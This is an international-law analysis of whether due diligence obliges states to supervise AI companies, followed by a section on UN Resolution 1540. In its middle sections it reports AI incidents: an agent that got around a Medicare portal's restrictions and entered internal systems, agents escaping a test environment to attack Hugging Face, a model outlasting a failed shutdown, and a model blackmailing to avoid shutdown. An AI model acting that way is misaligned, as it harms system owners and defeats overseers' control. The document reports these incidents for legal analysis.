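**Knowledge** is the usual starting point. A state that knows of a danger and can act must do so, as the *Alabama*, *Corfu Channel* and Tehran embassy cases show. In several fields, courts also accept constructive knowledge, meaning what the state ought to have known. The ICJ did so for genocide, as did the European Court of Human Rights for policing in *Osman* (1998), where it held that the police must act if they knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life.

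It is less clear whether constructive knowledge is always enough. The word "knowingly" in *Corfu Channel* can support a narrower rule, and governments have been cautious about computer attacks. According to UNIDIR, a 2021 report by a UN group of governmental experts treats a state as having the relevant knowledge if it is aware of an attack from its territory or another state has notified it in good faith. The experts did not expect states to monitor all computer activity on their territory. Oyarzábal called for the Commission to examine the "ought to have known" standard more closely. He linked it to the vigilance expected of good government and argued that states should know more as technology improves.

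Suppose the treaty requires each party to take all measures in its power to prevent training runs above the cap. The invented Firm F reported its run as four smaller jobs, so officials in State B had no actual knowledge of a breach. A court could well find that B should have known if the four jobs ran one after another in the same building on the same model and nobody compared the reports. B would have a good defence if F had forged its records well enough to deceive a competent inspector. State A, where F is incorporated, may have received no reports at all, and would have to explain whether it should have asked for them.

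Due diligence depends on a state's **capacity**, meaning both its influence over the persons causing the risk and its means to use that influence. In the climate opinion, the Court expected more of states with developed economies and administrations. It accepted that a state without the resources to obtain scientific information and act on it may not be at fault for failing to take preventive measures, but held that limited means do not justify undue delay or a general exemption. These rulings are compatible with the *Alabama* award, because a government may lack inspectors due to poverty but cannot excuse itself by citing a gap in its statutes that its legislature could have filled.

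Adjusting the standard to each state's means is fair to poor states, but it could encourage companies to move to where the standard is lowest. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea addressed this risk in its 2011 opinion on seabed mining. It is also uncertain how far a state must use its influence over a company's work abroad. The ICJ refers to activities under a state's "jurisdiction or control", which may reach beyond its territory. Oyarzábal noted that human rights bodies increasingly expect states to regulate businesses to prevent violations in other countries, but that the Commission had barely examined whether due diligence is tied to territory. For Firm F, this uncertainty makes B's duty as host state easier to establish than A's.

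A state owes more effort when the risk is more serious. The arbitrators said so in 1872, and the ICJ repeated in 2025 that the standard is more demanding when the possible harm is more probable and severe. A small chance of catastrophe can therefore require more effort than a likely nuisance. The minimum risk that triggers the duty remains in dispute. The environmental duty begins with a risk of "significant" harm, whereas *Corfu Channel* refers only to acts contrary to other states' rights. Oyarzábal reported that several governments in the climate proceedings had argued for a lower threshold and for a duty that extends beyond environmental harm.

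Courts agree most on the need for **laws and enforcement**. A state needs legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, and must be vigilant enough to make them work. It has some choice about the means, but a licensing statute without inspectors would rarely be enough for a dangerous industry, and neither would inspectors who never check what companies tell them. The Court also treated risk assessment and, where appropriate, notifying and consulting other states as parts of due diligence.

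**The standard also rises over time.** According to the climate opinion, a state must keep up with scientific and technical knowledge and use readily available technology that reduces the risk. Current international standards, including some that are not binding, help define what is reasonable. The duty also becomes more demanding as a country grows richer. A state may therefore breach the duty today with measures that satisfied it ten years ago, even though the treaty text is the same.

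The Court had an unusually firm basis for applying this principle in the climate case because it could treat the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, as the best available science. Where no comparable body exists, a government can more easily argue that experts disagree, though the Court held that uncertainty does not justify delay when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, and that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of risk. However, the Court described the precautionary approach as a guide "where applicable", so states could still dispute how far it extends beyond the environment.

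In its climate opinion, the ICJ described the standard for preventing climate harm as "stringent" and called for heightened vigilance, but it left "stringent" largely undefined. Ridings observed that neither the ICJ nor the law of the sea tribunal had explained what a stringent standard requires that a lower one does not. A government still has to work out how many inspections a stringent duty requires.

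### Whether harm has to happen first

A state that fails to supervise a dangerous company may not have breached its duty if nothing goes wrong. Under Article 14 of the ILC Articles, a state breaches an obligation to prevent a given event when the event occurs. The ICJ applied this rule in *Bosnian Genocide*, holding that a state must act as soon as it should know of a serious risk of genocide, but is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if it takes place.

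*Pulp Mills* shows that a state can breach other duties without proof of harm, since Uruguay breached its duty to notify though no pollution was proven. In its climate example, the ICJ also describes failure to regulate as a possible wrong in itself.

Distinguishing the duty to prevent an event from the duty to maintain a system of control makes these positions easier to reconcile. For a cap on AI training, the event might be the forbidden run itself, even if the model never hurt anyone. If State B had no licensing law and no firm ever exceeded the cap, it might not be responsible under a duty to prevent runs, but it would still breach an express duty to license and inspect data centres.

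### One rule, many duties or a rule of responsibility

Lawyers disagree about whether due diligence is a general duty in its own right or only a measure of the effort that other rules require. The answer affects activities that no treaty covers. If *Corfu Channel* states a general duty, a state must act against any private conduct on its territory that it knows will violate another state's rights. Otherwise, a claimant must first find a rule that obliges the state to protect the interest at stake.

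The case for a general duty has become stronger as governments have invoked *Corfu Channel* for cyberattacks. But UNIDIR records that states still disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace, and in 2015 the UN experts included it among voluntary norms. Ridings also points out that the duty's content is unclear, because a duty not to harm the rights of other states does not specify which rights trigger it. In a lecture on the climate opinion, Ridings asked whether the ICJ had allowed for a general customary duty or limited due diligence to a standard attached to other obligations.

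Schmid and Erceiş prefer to treat due diligence as a bundle of obligations. Most are primary rules, but a few, such as the care needed to avoid complicity in another state's wrong, are hard to classify. This view fits the decided cases best. The *Alabama* arbitrators applied a treaty written for the dispute, *Pulp Mills* rested on a river treaty, and the duty in *Bosnian Genocide* came from the Genocide Convention. *Corfu Channel* and the climate opinion relied on general law, but *Corfu Channel* concerned a known danger to ships and the climate opinion a risk to the environment. A court could extend these general-law duties to a new industry, but it would have to justify each extension.

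Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021) proposes a more radical change in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, arguing that due diligence could become a secondary rule. On this view, the International Law Commission made several of its secondary rules by generalizing from primary rules in particular fields, and lawyers could do the same with due diligence. Courts could then use it to determine state responsibility for the conduct of private actors across different areas of law.

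Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes this as a direction for future practice, not as existing law. The proposal would also have to overcome the ICJ's objection to the overall control test, that a state is responsible only for its own conduct. If a state's negligence made the private act its own, the proposal would attribute far more conduct to states than the test the Court rejected. If negligence made the state responsible only for its own carelessness, the proposal would still have to define what care the state owed, which the primary rules do now.

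### The Commission leaves it out, then takes it up again

The idea that a negligent government is responsible for harm caused by private actors is older than the ILC Articles, and the Commission considered it repeatedly while drafting them. Ago's fourth report, in 1972, included a 1913 British instruction to consuls abroad that a government unable to control an insurrection was not liable for the damage unless it had been negligent and might have prevented it. In 1978 the Commission adopted a draft article on obligations to prevent an event, which was still in the complete draft of 1996. By 2001 the Commission had dropped it as a separate article and kept only the rule on timing in Article 14.

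The final text contains no general rule of due diligence. The Schmid and Erceiş article attributes this to the Commission's decision not to make fault a general condition of responsibility. The Commission's commentary on Article 2 gives a related reason, that the required standard varies with the purpose of each obligation. Treaties and custom therefore still determine when a state owes due diligence and how much.

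The Commission did write a duty of this kind for one field, cross-border harm from hazardous activities. Its 2001 articles require the state of origin to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm or at least minimize the risk. The articles cover activities that international law does not prohibit, such as running a dangerous plant.

The International Law Commission returned to the general question in May 2025, when it added due diligence to its programme of work and appointed Penelope Ridings as special rapporteur, according to its *Due diligence in international law* (2026). Ridings plans to map the practice of states and courts over time and across subjects. She has asked whether due diligence brings fault-based responsibility, which the Commission had discarded, back into the law "through the back door".

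Her first report, dated March 2026, surveyed the material from the late nineteenth century onwards. In July, Oyarzábal agreed with her that it was too early to decide whether due diligence is a primary or a secondary rule. He warned against treating environmental law, which has the most detailed practice, as a template for every subject. A study group of the International Law Association, a private body of international lawyers, had already tried to find out how far different branches of law shared an understanding of the concept, beginning with French and Stephens (2014), *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*. According to Oyarzábal, the association discontinued the group because it lacked a workable method for comparing those branches.

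The Commission has not yet adopted any rules on the subject. According to Penelope Ridings's website, the UN General Assembly's legal committee will begin discussing the first report on 26 October 2026, and Ridings has asked states for examples of their practice to use in the second report.

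## Whether existing law already obliges states to supervise AI firms

No treaty yet limits how companies develop the most powerful AI models. In May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding treaty on the risks of AI, but its drafters deliberately kept to general principles about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a company's model did serious harm in another country today, the injured state would have to rely mainly on older rules not written for AI.

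Some lawyers think existing international law already requires governments to supervise AI companies. One argument starts from the possibility of a global catastrophe and relies on precaution and human rights. Another starts from a state's control over its territory and relies on due diligence. Both are plausible, but each depends on a legal step that no international court has yet taken.

### The argument from precaution

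Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, contend that states already have a duty to act against the risk of human extinction from AI. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI might escape human control and do irreversible harm to humanity. Nobody knows how likely this is, but experts generally agree that the probability is above zero.
2. International law contains a precautionary principle. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, when serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it.
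3. This principle has spread beyond environmental law and is now a general principle of international law.
4. It obliges states to act, and does not merely excuse them if they choose to.
5. States must protect the right to life as well as respect it. Read together with precaution, that duty requires them to regulate the development of AI.

Precaution exists for cases in which the science is unsettled, so disagreement among scientists does not defeat the argument. Small island states faced such disagreement in the climate negotiations, and in 1991 Vanuatu's ambassador said they could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us". Opinion on AI is similarly divided. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The Chamber of Progress, a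 technology industry group, dismissed such scenarios as "speculative fiction" when it opposed a California safety bill.

Still, uncertainty about how likely an accepted danger is differs from disagreement about whether the danger exists. Druzin and colleagues place extinction by AI in the second category, where a legal duty is hardest to establish. But the ICJ's climate opinion sets a fairly low bar, because it requires only plausible indications of risk, and a risk can be plausible without a scientific consensus.

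The claim that precaution is now a general principle is easier to dispute. Druzin and colleagues support it by citing treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement that lets members restrict food imports provisionally when the evidence is insufficient. The EU's General Court has also extended precaution from the environment to health and consumer safety. But they acknowledge contrary authority. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that in general international law the principle applied only to the environment. A WTO panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as general or customary law. The law of the sea tribunal's seabed chamber went a little further in 2011, but described only "a trend" towards custom.

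Most of the supporting examples also concern substances or organisms that harm people physically, such as a pesticide residue or a modified crop. A court could apply these by analogy to software that acts against its operators' wishes, but that would extend the law.

It is also unclear how much the precautionary principle demands. The Rio wording rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures, but a government could accept that and still conclude that no such measure was available. Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a former ICJ judge, wrote that precaution could be understood "potentially as an obligation to take action". Druzin and colleagues find support for this reading in the seabed chamber's 2011 opinion, which linked precaution to the due diligence that states owe when they sponsor mining companies. But those states already had a treaty duty to supervise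 the miners, and precaution helped to determine how much care they owed. Whether states have a duty to supervise AI companies is still in dispute.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that precaution can forbid both regulation and inaction, since both carry risks. Opponents of AI rules similarly warn that regulation would delay the technology's benefits. The Rio formula avoids part of this difficulty because it covers only serious or irreversible damage and only cost-effective measures. Governments must still decide which measures are worth their cost, and they will disagree.

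The human rights step may hold without the others. Silja Vöneky, a law professor at Freiburg, said in an interview with Sonntagsblatt (*KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*) that human rights law requires states to examine and reduce massive risks even when their probability is low or unclear. She based this on states' duty to protect the right to life against others as well as to refrain from violating it themselves, not on precaution as a general principle.

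States owe human rights duties chiefly to people within their jurisdiction. This is a serious obstacle for a foreign victim of an ordinary accident, but it matters less for a threat to everyone, because a government that ignored such a threat would also be failing its own population. The need for immediacy is a greater obstacle. The *Osman* test for policing requires a real and immediate risk to an identified person, and a possible catastrophe at some unknown date is neither immediate nor specific to anyone. For a claim to succeed, a court would have to accept a looser test for dangers to the whole population.

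Even if every step of this argument holds, existing law would oblige states to make an effort to supervise AI firms but would not limit computation. Without a treaty, the hypothetical Firm F's training run would not be unlawful merely because of its size. State B, which hosts F's data centre, might still be at fault if it had no means of assessing whether such runs were dangerous.

### Agents developed on a state's territory

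The argument from territory applies the ordinary duty of due diligence to a new technology, without relying on extinction risk or precaution. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security post by staff of the Partnership on AI, an AI policy organization, concludes that states "arguably" must exercise care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. On this view, the duty also protects foreign companies and individuals, and it applies whether an agent malfunctions or someone misuses it.

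The argument's main weakness, according to the post, is that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harm, and agents may do things that nobody predicted. A state could then argue that it had no reason to guard against them.

The strength of that defence depends on what the state had to foresee. If it had to foresee that a particular agent would enter a particular computer system, it would almost never be responsible. If it is enough to know that agents sometimes break into systems while pursuing ordinary tasks, the defence fails as soon as such incidents become well known. The ICJ's reasoning in *Bosnian Genocide* favours the broader approach, because the Court asked whether Serbia should have known of a serious risk and did not require certainty that a massacre would follow. But Serbia's leaders knew who was threatened and where, whereas a regulator who knows only that agents can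 misbehave has much less to act on.

Several states may also share supervision, because a company may develop an agent in one country, run it on servers in another and sell it to a customer in a third. Each state would owe due diligence only for the activities within its power. For instance, the home state could require safety tests before release, while the state hosting the servers would be better placed to require logs from the data centre.

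### Harm without physical damage

Environmental law includes a more specific duty, usually called the no-harm rule. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, describe it as a duty to prevent significant cross-border harm to persons, property or the environment, and trace it back at least to the 1941 *Trail Smelter* award. The rule covers lawful as well as unlawful activities, which makes it attractive for AI because training a model or releasing an agent is usually legal.

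The no-harm rule's origins limit it, though. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm apply only to activities that risk such harm "through their physical consequences". That covers smoke and polluted water, but not stolen files or a false story that an agent spreads before an election. The Commission was codifying one field and did not rule out a wider customary rule, but a claimant seeking to apply the no-harm rule to lost data or lost trust would have to prove that states accept that wider rule.

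Some AI harms are physical but cross the border as data. Suppose an AI agent running in one state shuts down a power grid in another, and hospital patients die. A narrow reader of the Commission's text could argue that running the agent had no physical consequences across the border until the grid failed. But a court would probably focus on the deaths. It would be odd if a state had to prevent a factory from poisoning people across the border but could ignore software on its territory that was likely to kill them.

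The no-harm rule therefore fits the worst incidents better than the common ones. A pathogen designed with a model's help would cause the kind of harm the rule has traditionally covered. Most incidents that governments have dealt with so far involve unauthorized access to computers, where the rule is weakest.

### The dispute over cyberspace

Governments were debating due diligence for computer attacks before AI agents became common, and that debate also covers agents that act online. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" by digital means. The experts called this a voluntary, non-binding norm, and the General Assembly adopted their report by consensus.

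The norm also fits private conduct poorly. An internationally wrongful act is an act of a state, so the norm's wording may not cover a break-in by a company's agent that no government directed. The rule in *Corfu Channel* (1949) is wider because it covers acts contrary to the rights of other states. Coco and de Souza Dias note that most but not all such acts are internationally wrongful.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* takes the opposite view, that a binding duty already exists in customary law. Under its Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have "serious adverse consequences" for them. The rule's wording does not require physical damage, but it excludes minor incidents.

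States are divided. In April 2020, after cyberattacks that exploited the coronavirus pandemic, the European Union called on every country to exercise due diligence and act against attackers operating from its territory. Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden made a similar joint statement at an informal Security Council meeting that May, as did Poland and Italy separately, without using the term "due diligence". These statements show broad support for the conduct, but they are weaker evidence of a legal duty, because a government can call for it without believing that the law requires it.

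Coco and de Souza Dias list at least four states that are sceptical of a customary due diligence rule for cyberspace: Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Argentina spoke at a UN working group in February 2020, and the other three published their views over the next sixteen months. The British government argued in June 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule, because states had called the norm non-binding. New Zealand was less categorical, saying it was not convinced that such a rule existed. It added that any such rule should apply only where a state actually knew of the harmful activity, which would excuse a government that had never looked for it.

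Some of the resistance comes from the burden the duty might impose. A country with many servers could face complaints about every attack that passed through them, including attacks it had no practical way to detect. Governments also worry about being pushed to monitor private traffic more closely. These concerns are weaker for a handful of AI laboratories, which officials can identify and question much more easily than anonymous hackers.

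Coco and de Souza Dias think both sides have framed the dispute badly. Like Schmid and Erceiş, they find due diligence in many separate obligations, so states can have these duties without agreeing on a rule called "cyber due diligence". International law applies to computers unless states make an exception, so existing duties to protect others also apply online. The two lawyers describe the result as a patchwork of four sets of duties. The table applies their scheme to two AI cases, which are not their own examples.

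| Existing duty | Whom or what it protects | A firm's agent copies files from a foreign government portal | A model helps cause mass deaths abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *Corfu Channel* duty | The rights of other states | Possible, if the state knew and the entry infringed the other state's rights | Likely to apply, if the state knew |
| The no-harm rule | Persons, property and the environment | Doubtful, because the harm is slight and not physical | The clearest fit |
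| Human rights duties | People within the state's jurisdiction | Weak, especially if the files hold no personal data | Strong for the state's own population, disputed for foreigners |
| Duties under the laws of war | Mainly people caught up in armed conflict | None in peacetime | Only in connection with an armed conflict |

This approach answers the claim that no binding duty exists until states agree on a special rule for cyberspace. Its drawback is that each duty keeps its own conditions and limits. If a private agent enters a foreign system, reads some files and leaves, its conduct may not fully meet the conditions of any one duty, and a claimant cannot combine several partial breaches into a complete one.

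### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how these rules would work in practice. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test of its abilities. On 18 June 2026 the agent tried to get information from a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions, reached internal systems behind the site, opened non-public files and wrote files of its own to a server. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said the agent had "scaled the fence".

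OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August while investigating misaligned activity by its models. Thirty days later, on 10 September, it reported the intrusion to the agency that runs the portal, through a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. The agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public on 23 September.

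The known damage was small. Albanese said there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the network, and OpenAI said it had found no sign that its agent had opened patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its models "took actions we did not intend" while looking up answers on several Australian government websites. TechRadar named one federal and two state bodies whose systems the agent may also have reached, but investigators had not confirmed this.

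Nothing suggests that the intrusion was an act of the United States. OpenAI is a private company, and no report describes an American official ordering or supervising the test. Australia would therefore have to show that the United States failed to exercise due diligence.

*Corfu Channel* offers the best starting point for establishing an obligation, because Australia could argue that unauthorized entry into a government system infringed its sovereign rights. The United States could reply that sovereignty restrains only states, and that a private break-in is a crime under national law. Rule 6 of the *Tallinn Manual* would also require serious adverse consequences. One intrusion into a statistics portal, with no known disclosure of personal data, probably falls short of that threshold, though the confirmed loss of files from several agencies would strengthen the argument. The no-harm rule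 is even less promising, because nobody has identified any physical harm.

The public accounts give no sign that American officials knew of the intrusion in June. OpenAI itself did not find it until nearly eight weeks later, and Albanese said investigators would ask why Australian systems had missed it. It would be hard to argue that Washington should have detected one agent's behaviour inside a private company's test. Australia would have a better case if American agencies learned of the intrusion after 11 August and kept quiet, because their silence would resemble Albania's failure to warn of the mines in *Corfu Channel*, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

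The United States, as OpenAI's home state, clearly had the power to regulate the company. The government had shown that it could intervene in the industry in June 2026, when it ordered the suspension of access to models made by Anthropic, another American developer. That order is only limited evidence of capacity, because cutting off access to a model requires much less knowledge than monitoring experiments inside a laboratory. Capacity also includes the power to legislate, so gaps in American law would be no excuse.

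American law already made it a crime to break into computers intentionally, but that statute was aimed at human intruders and may not cover a company whose agent did something unplanned. There was less regulation of the tests themselves. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 aimed to set standards for AI development and also covered cybersecurity, but the Trump administration revoked it. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down fully. The state passed a narrower law on transparency and incident reporting in 2025.

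Revoking an order is not itself a breach, since no international rule required the United States to keep it. But the revocation makes it harder for the government to claim it had never considered the problem. After *Bosnian Genocide*, the government also would not have a complete defence in arguing that the old rules might not have stopped this agent.

Australia would probably lose on these facts because the obligation is disputed, the harm is slight, and there is no evidence that the United States knew or should have known of the intrusion in time to prevent it.

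In the published accounts, Australia did not accuse the United States of breaching international law. Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and complained about the company's delay. TechRadar reported a warning of legal consequences, and Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) points towards prosecuting the company. Albanese spoke while in New York for the UN General Assembly, an obvious place to criticize Washington. But Australia may have held back for diplomatic reasons, since its rules for technology companies had already drawn American criticism. Its silence is therefore only weak evidence that it thinks the law imposes no duty, but it also gives supporters of such a duty no state practice to cite.

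Vöneky said that the law had not adequately settled whether the company, the state or both should be liable when an AI model does massive harm across borders. Tran (2026) likewise finds in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that rules on responsibility and compensation for cross-border AI harm remain underdeveloped, although such harm is inherent in how the industry's supply chains work.

### Foreseeability after July 2026

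The timing of the Medicare intrusion helps the United States, because a warning based on laboratory tests gives a regulator less reason to act than a series of real intrusions. In June 2026 the danger was already known, but in general terms. The Just Security post had warned of agents that escape control or cause cascading failures, and noted that one of Anthropic's models had used blackmail in a test to avoid being shut down. More than 300 experts had called for international limits on AI, citing deceptive and harmful behaviour by some systems.

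In July it emerged that OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, the attack lasted for days before Hugging Face itself raised the alarm. *AI Round-Up* (2026), the law firm Fladgate's summary of September's events, reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI confirmed containment failures. It cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds. On 20 September an automatic shutdown system failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

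The United States also had direct notice, because OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had gained unauthorized access to US government websites. After that, the United States could no longer plausibly claim it had no reason to expect such intrusions. Under a test of constructive knowledge, another break-in at a foreign ministry would be much harder to excuse than the one in June. Under New Zealand's test of actual knowledge, the earlier incidents might not be enough, and Australia would still have to show that officials knew of the particular operation.

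The companies' own warnings matter more to the argument from precaution. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, citing the risk of losing control of them. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed his call. A government cannot easily call a danger implausible when the people building the technology say they fear it. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, treat the warnings as a reason for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

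Warnings from executives are not scientific findings, and companies may have commercial reasons to ask for rules. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, suspected such motives when AI companies sought an exemption from competition law while lobbying for regulation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that laboratories already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the safety warnings were a "hoax".

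A court would not have to accept that assessment. Due diligence includes keeping up with scientific knowledge, so a government that rejected the warnings would need to show that it had examined them. The UN is setting up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI, whose reports could eventually provide the kind of shared evidence that the Court drew on for climate change.

Foreseeability also affects which precautions are reasonable. No regulator could guarantee that it would stop every agent that gets around an access restriction, but once officials know that such incidents recur, they could require companies to report them promptly and pass the warning on to the country affected. Such a rule would cost little to administer, and in the Medicare case it could have cut most of the thirty days Australia waited between OpenAI's discovery and its email.

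## Resolution 1540: a duty to legislate against private proliferators

Since 28 April 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has expressly required every UN member to legislate against private persons who make, hold or trade in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. For these weapons, a duty to regulate private persons therefore doesn't have to be derived from custom, precaution or human rights. The Council, the fifteen-member body with primary responsibility for international peace and security, created the duty within seven months of the first public proposal, and some writers now want something similar for AI.

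### The Khan network and the gap it exposed

In 2003 it emerged that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, led a private network that supplied sensitive nuclear technology. In February 2004 he confessed on television to sales that supported states' nuclear programmes and claimed to have acted alone. *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, describes a wider "privatization of proliferation" in the years before, as manufacturers, shippers and brokers increasingly sold goods and knowledge to countries seeking such weapons.

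Governments had already begun to worry about private buyers. The religious sect Aum Shinrikyo attacked Tokyo with nerve agents in 1995, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 made terrorism the Council's main concern. According to Ahlström's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute), the Khan affair showed that private persons could also be suppliers.

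The existing treaties dealt mainly with states. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the recognized nuclear powers promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone, and the other parties promise not to receive them. Pakistan had never joined the treaty. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention required its parties in any detail to pass criminal laws against private conduct, though the Biological Weapons Convention has a shorter clause on the subject. Groups of exporting countries, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, could update their guidelines quickly, but that group had only 40 members in 2004 and its guidelines were voluntary. A broker could work from a country that belonged to none of these groups and had weak laws.

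Amending the treaties would probably have taken years. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Security Council for a resolution instead. The United States and Britain discussed early drafts, then negotiated with the other permanent members, China, France and Russia. The ten elected members saw the text only after those five had agreed on it. The Council held an open meeting on 22 April 2004, at which more than 30 other states commented, and adopted the resolution unanimously six days later.

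### What the resolution requires

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) imposes three main obligations. The first, in paragraph 1, concerns the state's own conduct. A state must not give any form of support to non-state actors who try to develop, acquire, make, hold, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. If a ministry paid a smuggler of such weapons, the payment itself would breach this paragraph, and a claimant would not have to show that the smuggler's conduct counted as the state's.

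Paragraph 2 requires every state to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their means of delivery. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, and anyone who assists or finances these activities. The ban applies "in particular" to terrorist purposes but is not limited to them, so it also covers a trader who only wants money.

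This paragraph combines two kinds of duty. The duty to have a law is one of result, and an outsider can check it by reading the statute book. A state without such a law is in breach even if no smuggler has ever operated there. The duty to enforce the law is one of effort, much like due diligence, so one smuggler getting past competent customs officers does not by itself prove a breach.

Paragraph 3 matters most to ordinary companies, because it requires controls on materials with legitimate uses as well as on weapons. Each state must:

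- keep account of sensitive items and secure them during production, use, storage and transport;
- protect them physically;
- police its borders against illicit trafficking and brokering;
- control exports, transit and re-export, with checks on the final user and penalties for violations.

The export controls must extend to related services such as finance and transport, so they also cover banks and shipping companies. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004), a Chatham House briefing paper, notes that paragraph 3 of the resolution is not limited to private persons. A state must control these items whether a terrorist, a chemical company or a government laboratory holds them.

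The resolution's three main obligations all open with the word "Decides", and UN members agree in the Charter to carry out the Council's "decisions". In weaker paragraphs, the Council only "calls upon" states to draw up control lists, inform industry of its obligations and report on what they have done. Some accounts, including Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, nevertheless treat reporting as an obligation.

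### Whether Khan was a non-state actor

A footnote to the resolution defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. The definition therefore depends on whether a state has authorized the activity, regardless of the company's owner or motive. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst think it covers ordinary businesses, such as a company that transports chemical weapons without the necessary permission.

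Ahlström concludes that the definition covers the Khan network, which sold for profit, as well as terrorist groups with political aims. Paragraph 2 requires laws against transfers by non-state actors regardless of who receives the goods, so it covers sales to states, which were among Khan's customers.

Khan's official position complicates the answer, because he had run a government laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear programme. If he sold its technology without permission, he was a non-state actor under the resolution, but his conduct could still count as the state's under Article 7 of the ILC Articles, as in the *Caire* case. Such a sale could therefore be both a private crime that the state must punish and an act of the state, since the resolution defines whom the state must restrain and the ILC Articles determine whose conduct is attributed to it.

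The definition would be harder to apply if a government had secretly approved the sales. Approval that violated a treaty might not count as "lawful" authority, but the footnote does not specify whether national or international law determines lawfulness. If secret approval did count, the seller would not be a non-state actor, and paragraphs 1 and 2 would not apply. Paragraph 3 would still require effective export controls, and a government that secretly waived its own controls could hardly claim they were effective.

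### Law without ratification

The Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to decide on measures once it has found a threat to international peace. It usually uses this power to respond to a particular crisis, for instance by imposing sanctions on a government. Resolution 1540 instead sets general rules for every member, without naming a country or an end date. The only precedent was Resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of September 2001, which required all states to take wide-ranging measures against terrorism.

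The resolution bound states without their signature or ratification, because they had agreed to carry out the Council's decisions when they joined the UN. They could not enter reservations, and the resolution has no withdrawal clause. Under Article 103 of the Charter, these obligations prevail over conflicting ones in other treaties. The Council used this power cautiously, and paragraph 5 rules out any interpretation that would alter the parties' rights and obligations under the three main weapons treaties.

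National parliaments still have to pass the laws, and the resolution lets them follow their own procedures. But a state remains bound by the obligation even if its parliament refuses.

### The 1540 Committee and its record

The resolution also set up a committee of all fifteen Council members to monitor how states carry it out. The committee's first mandate was for at most two years, and the Council has extended it several times, most recently in Resolution 2663 of 30 November 2022. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022), that resolution extends the mandate until 30 November 2032 and requires the next comprehensive review before December 2027. A group of experts, which the Council formalized in 2011 with eight members, assists the committee.

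The Committee's main tool is a matrix, a table in which it records the laws and other measures a state has adopted for each element of the resolution. The 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* explains that these tables do not prejudge discussions elsewhere of whether a state has complied. A blank field might mean that a law is missing or only that information is missing, and a completed field does not show that officials enforce the law.

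The 1540 Committee (2025) counted 185 states that had reported at least once by October 2025, about 96 per cent of the UN's members, and gave the same figure in November. The Council had asked for first reports within six months, so the eight states that had not reported were 21 years late. Follow-up has been more limited. By August 2025, the Committee had received 539 first and additional reports, an average of fewer than two follow-ups per reporting state. Only two states had sent additional information during the latest reporting period.

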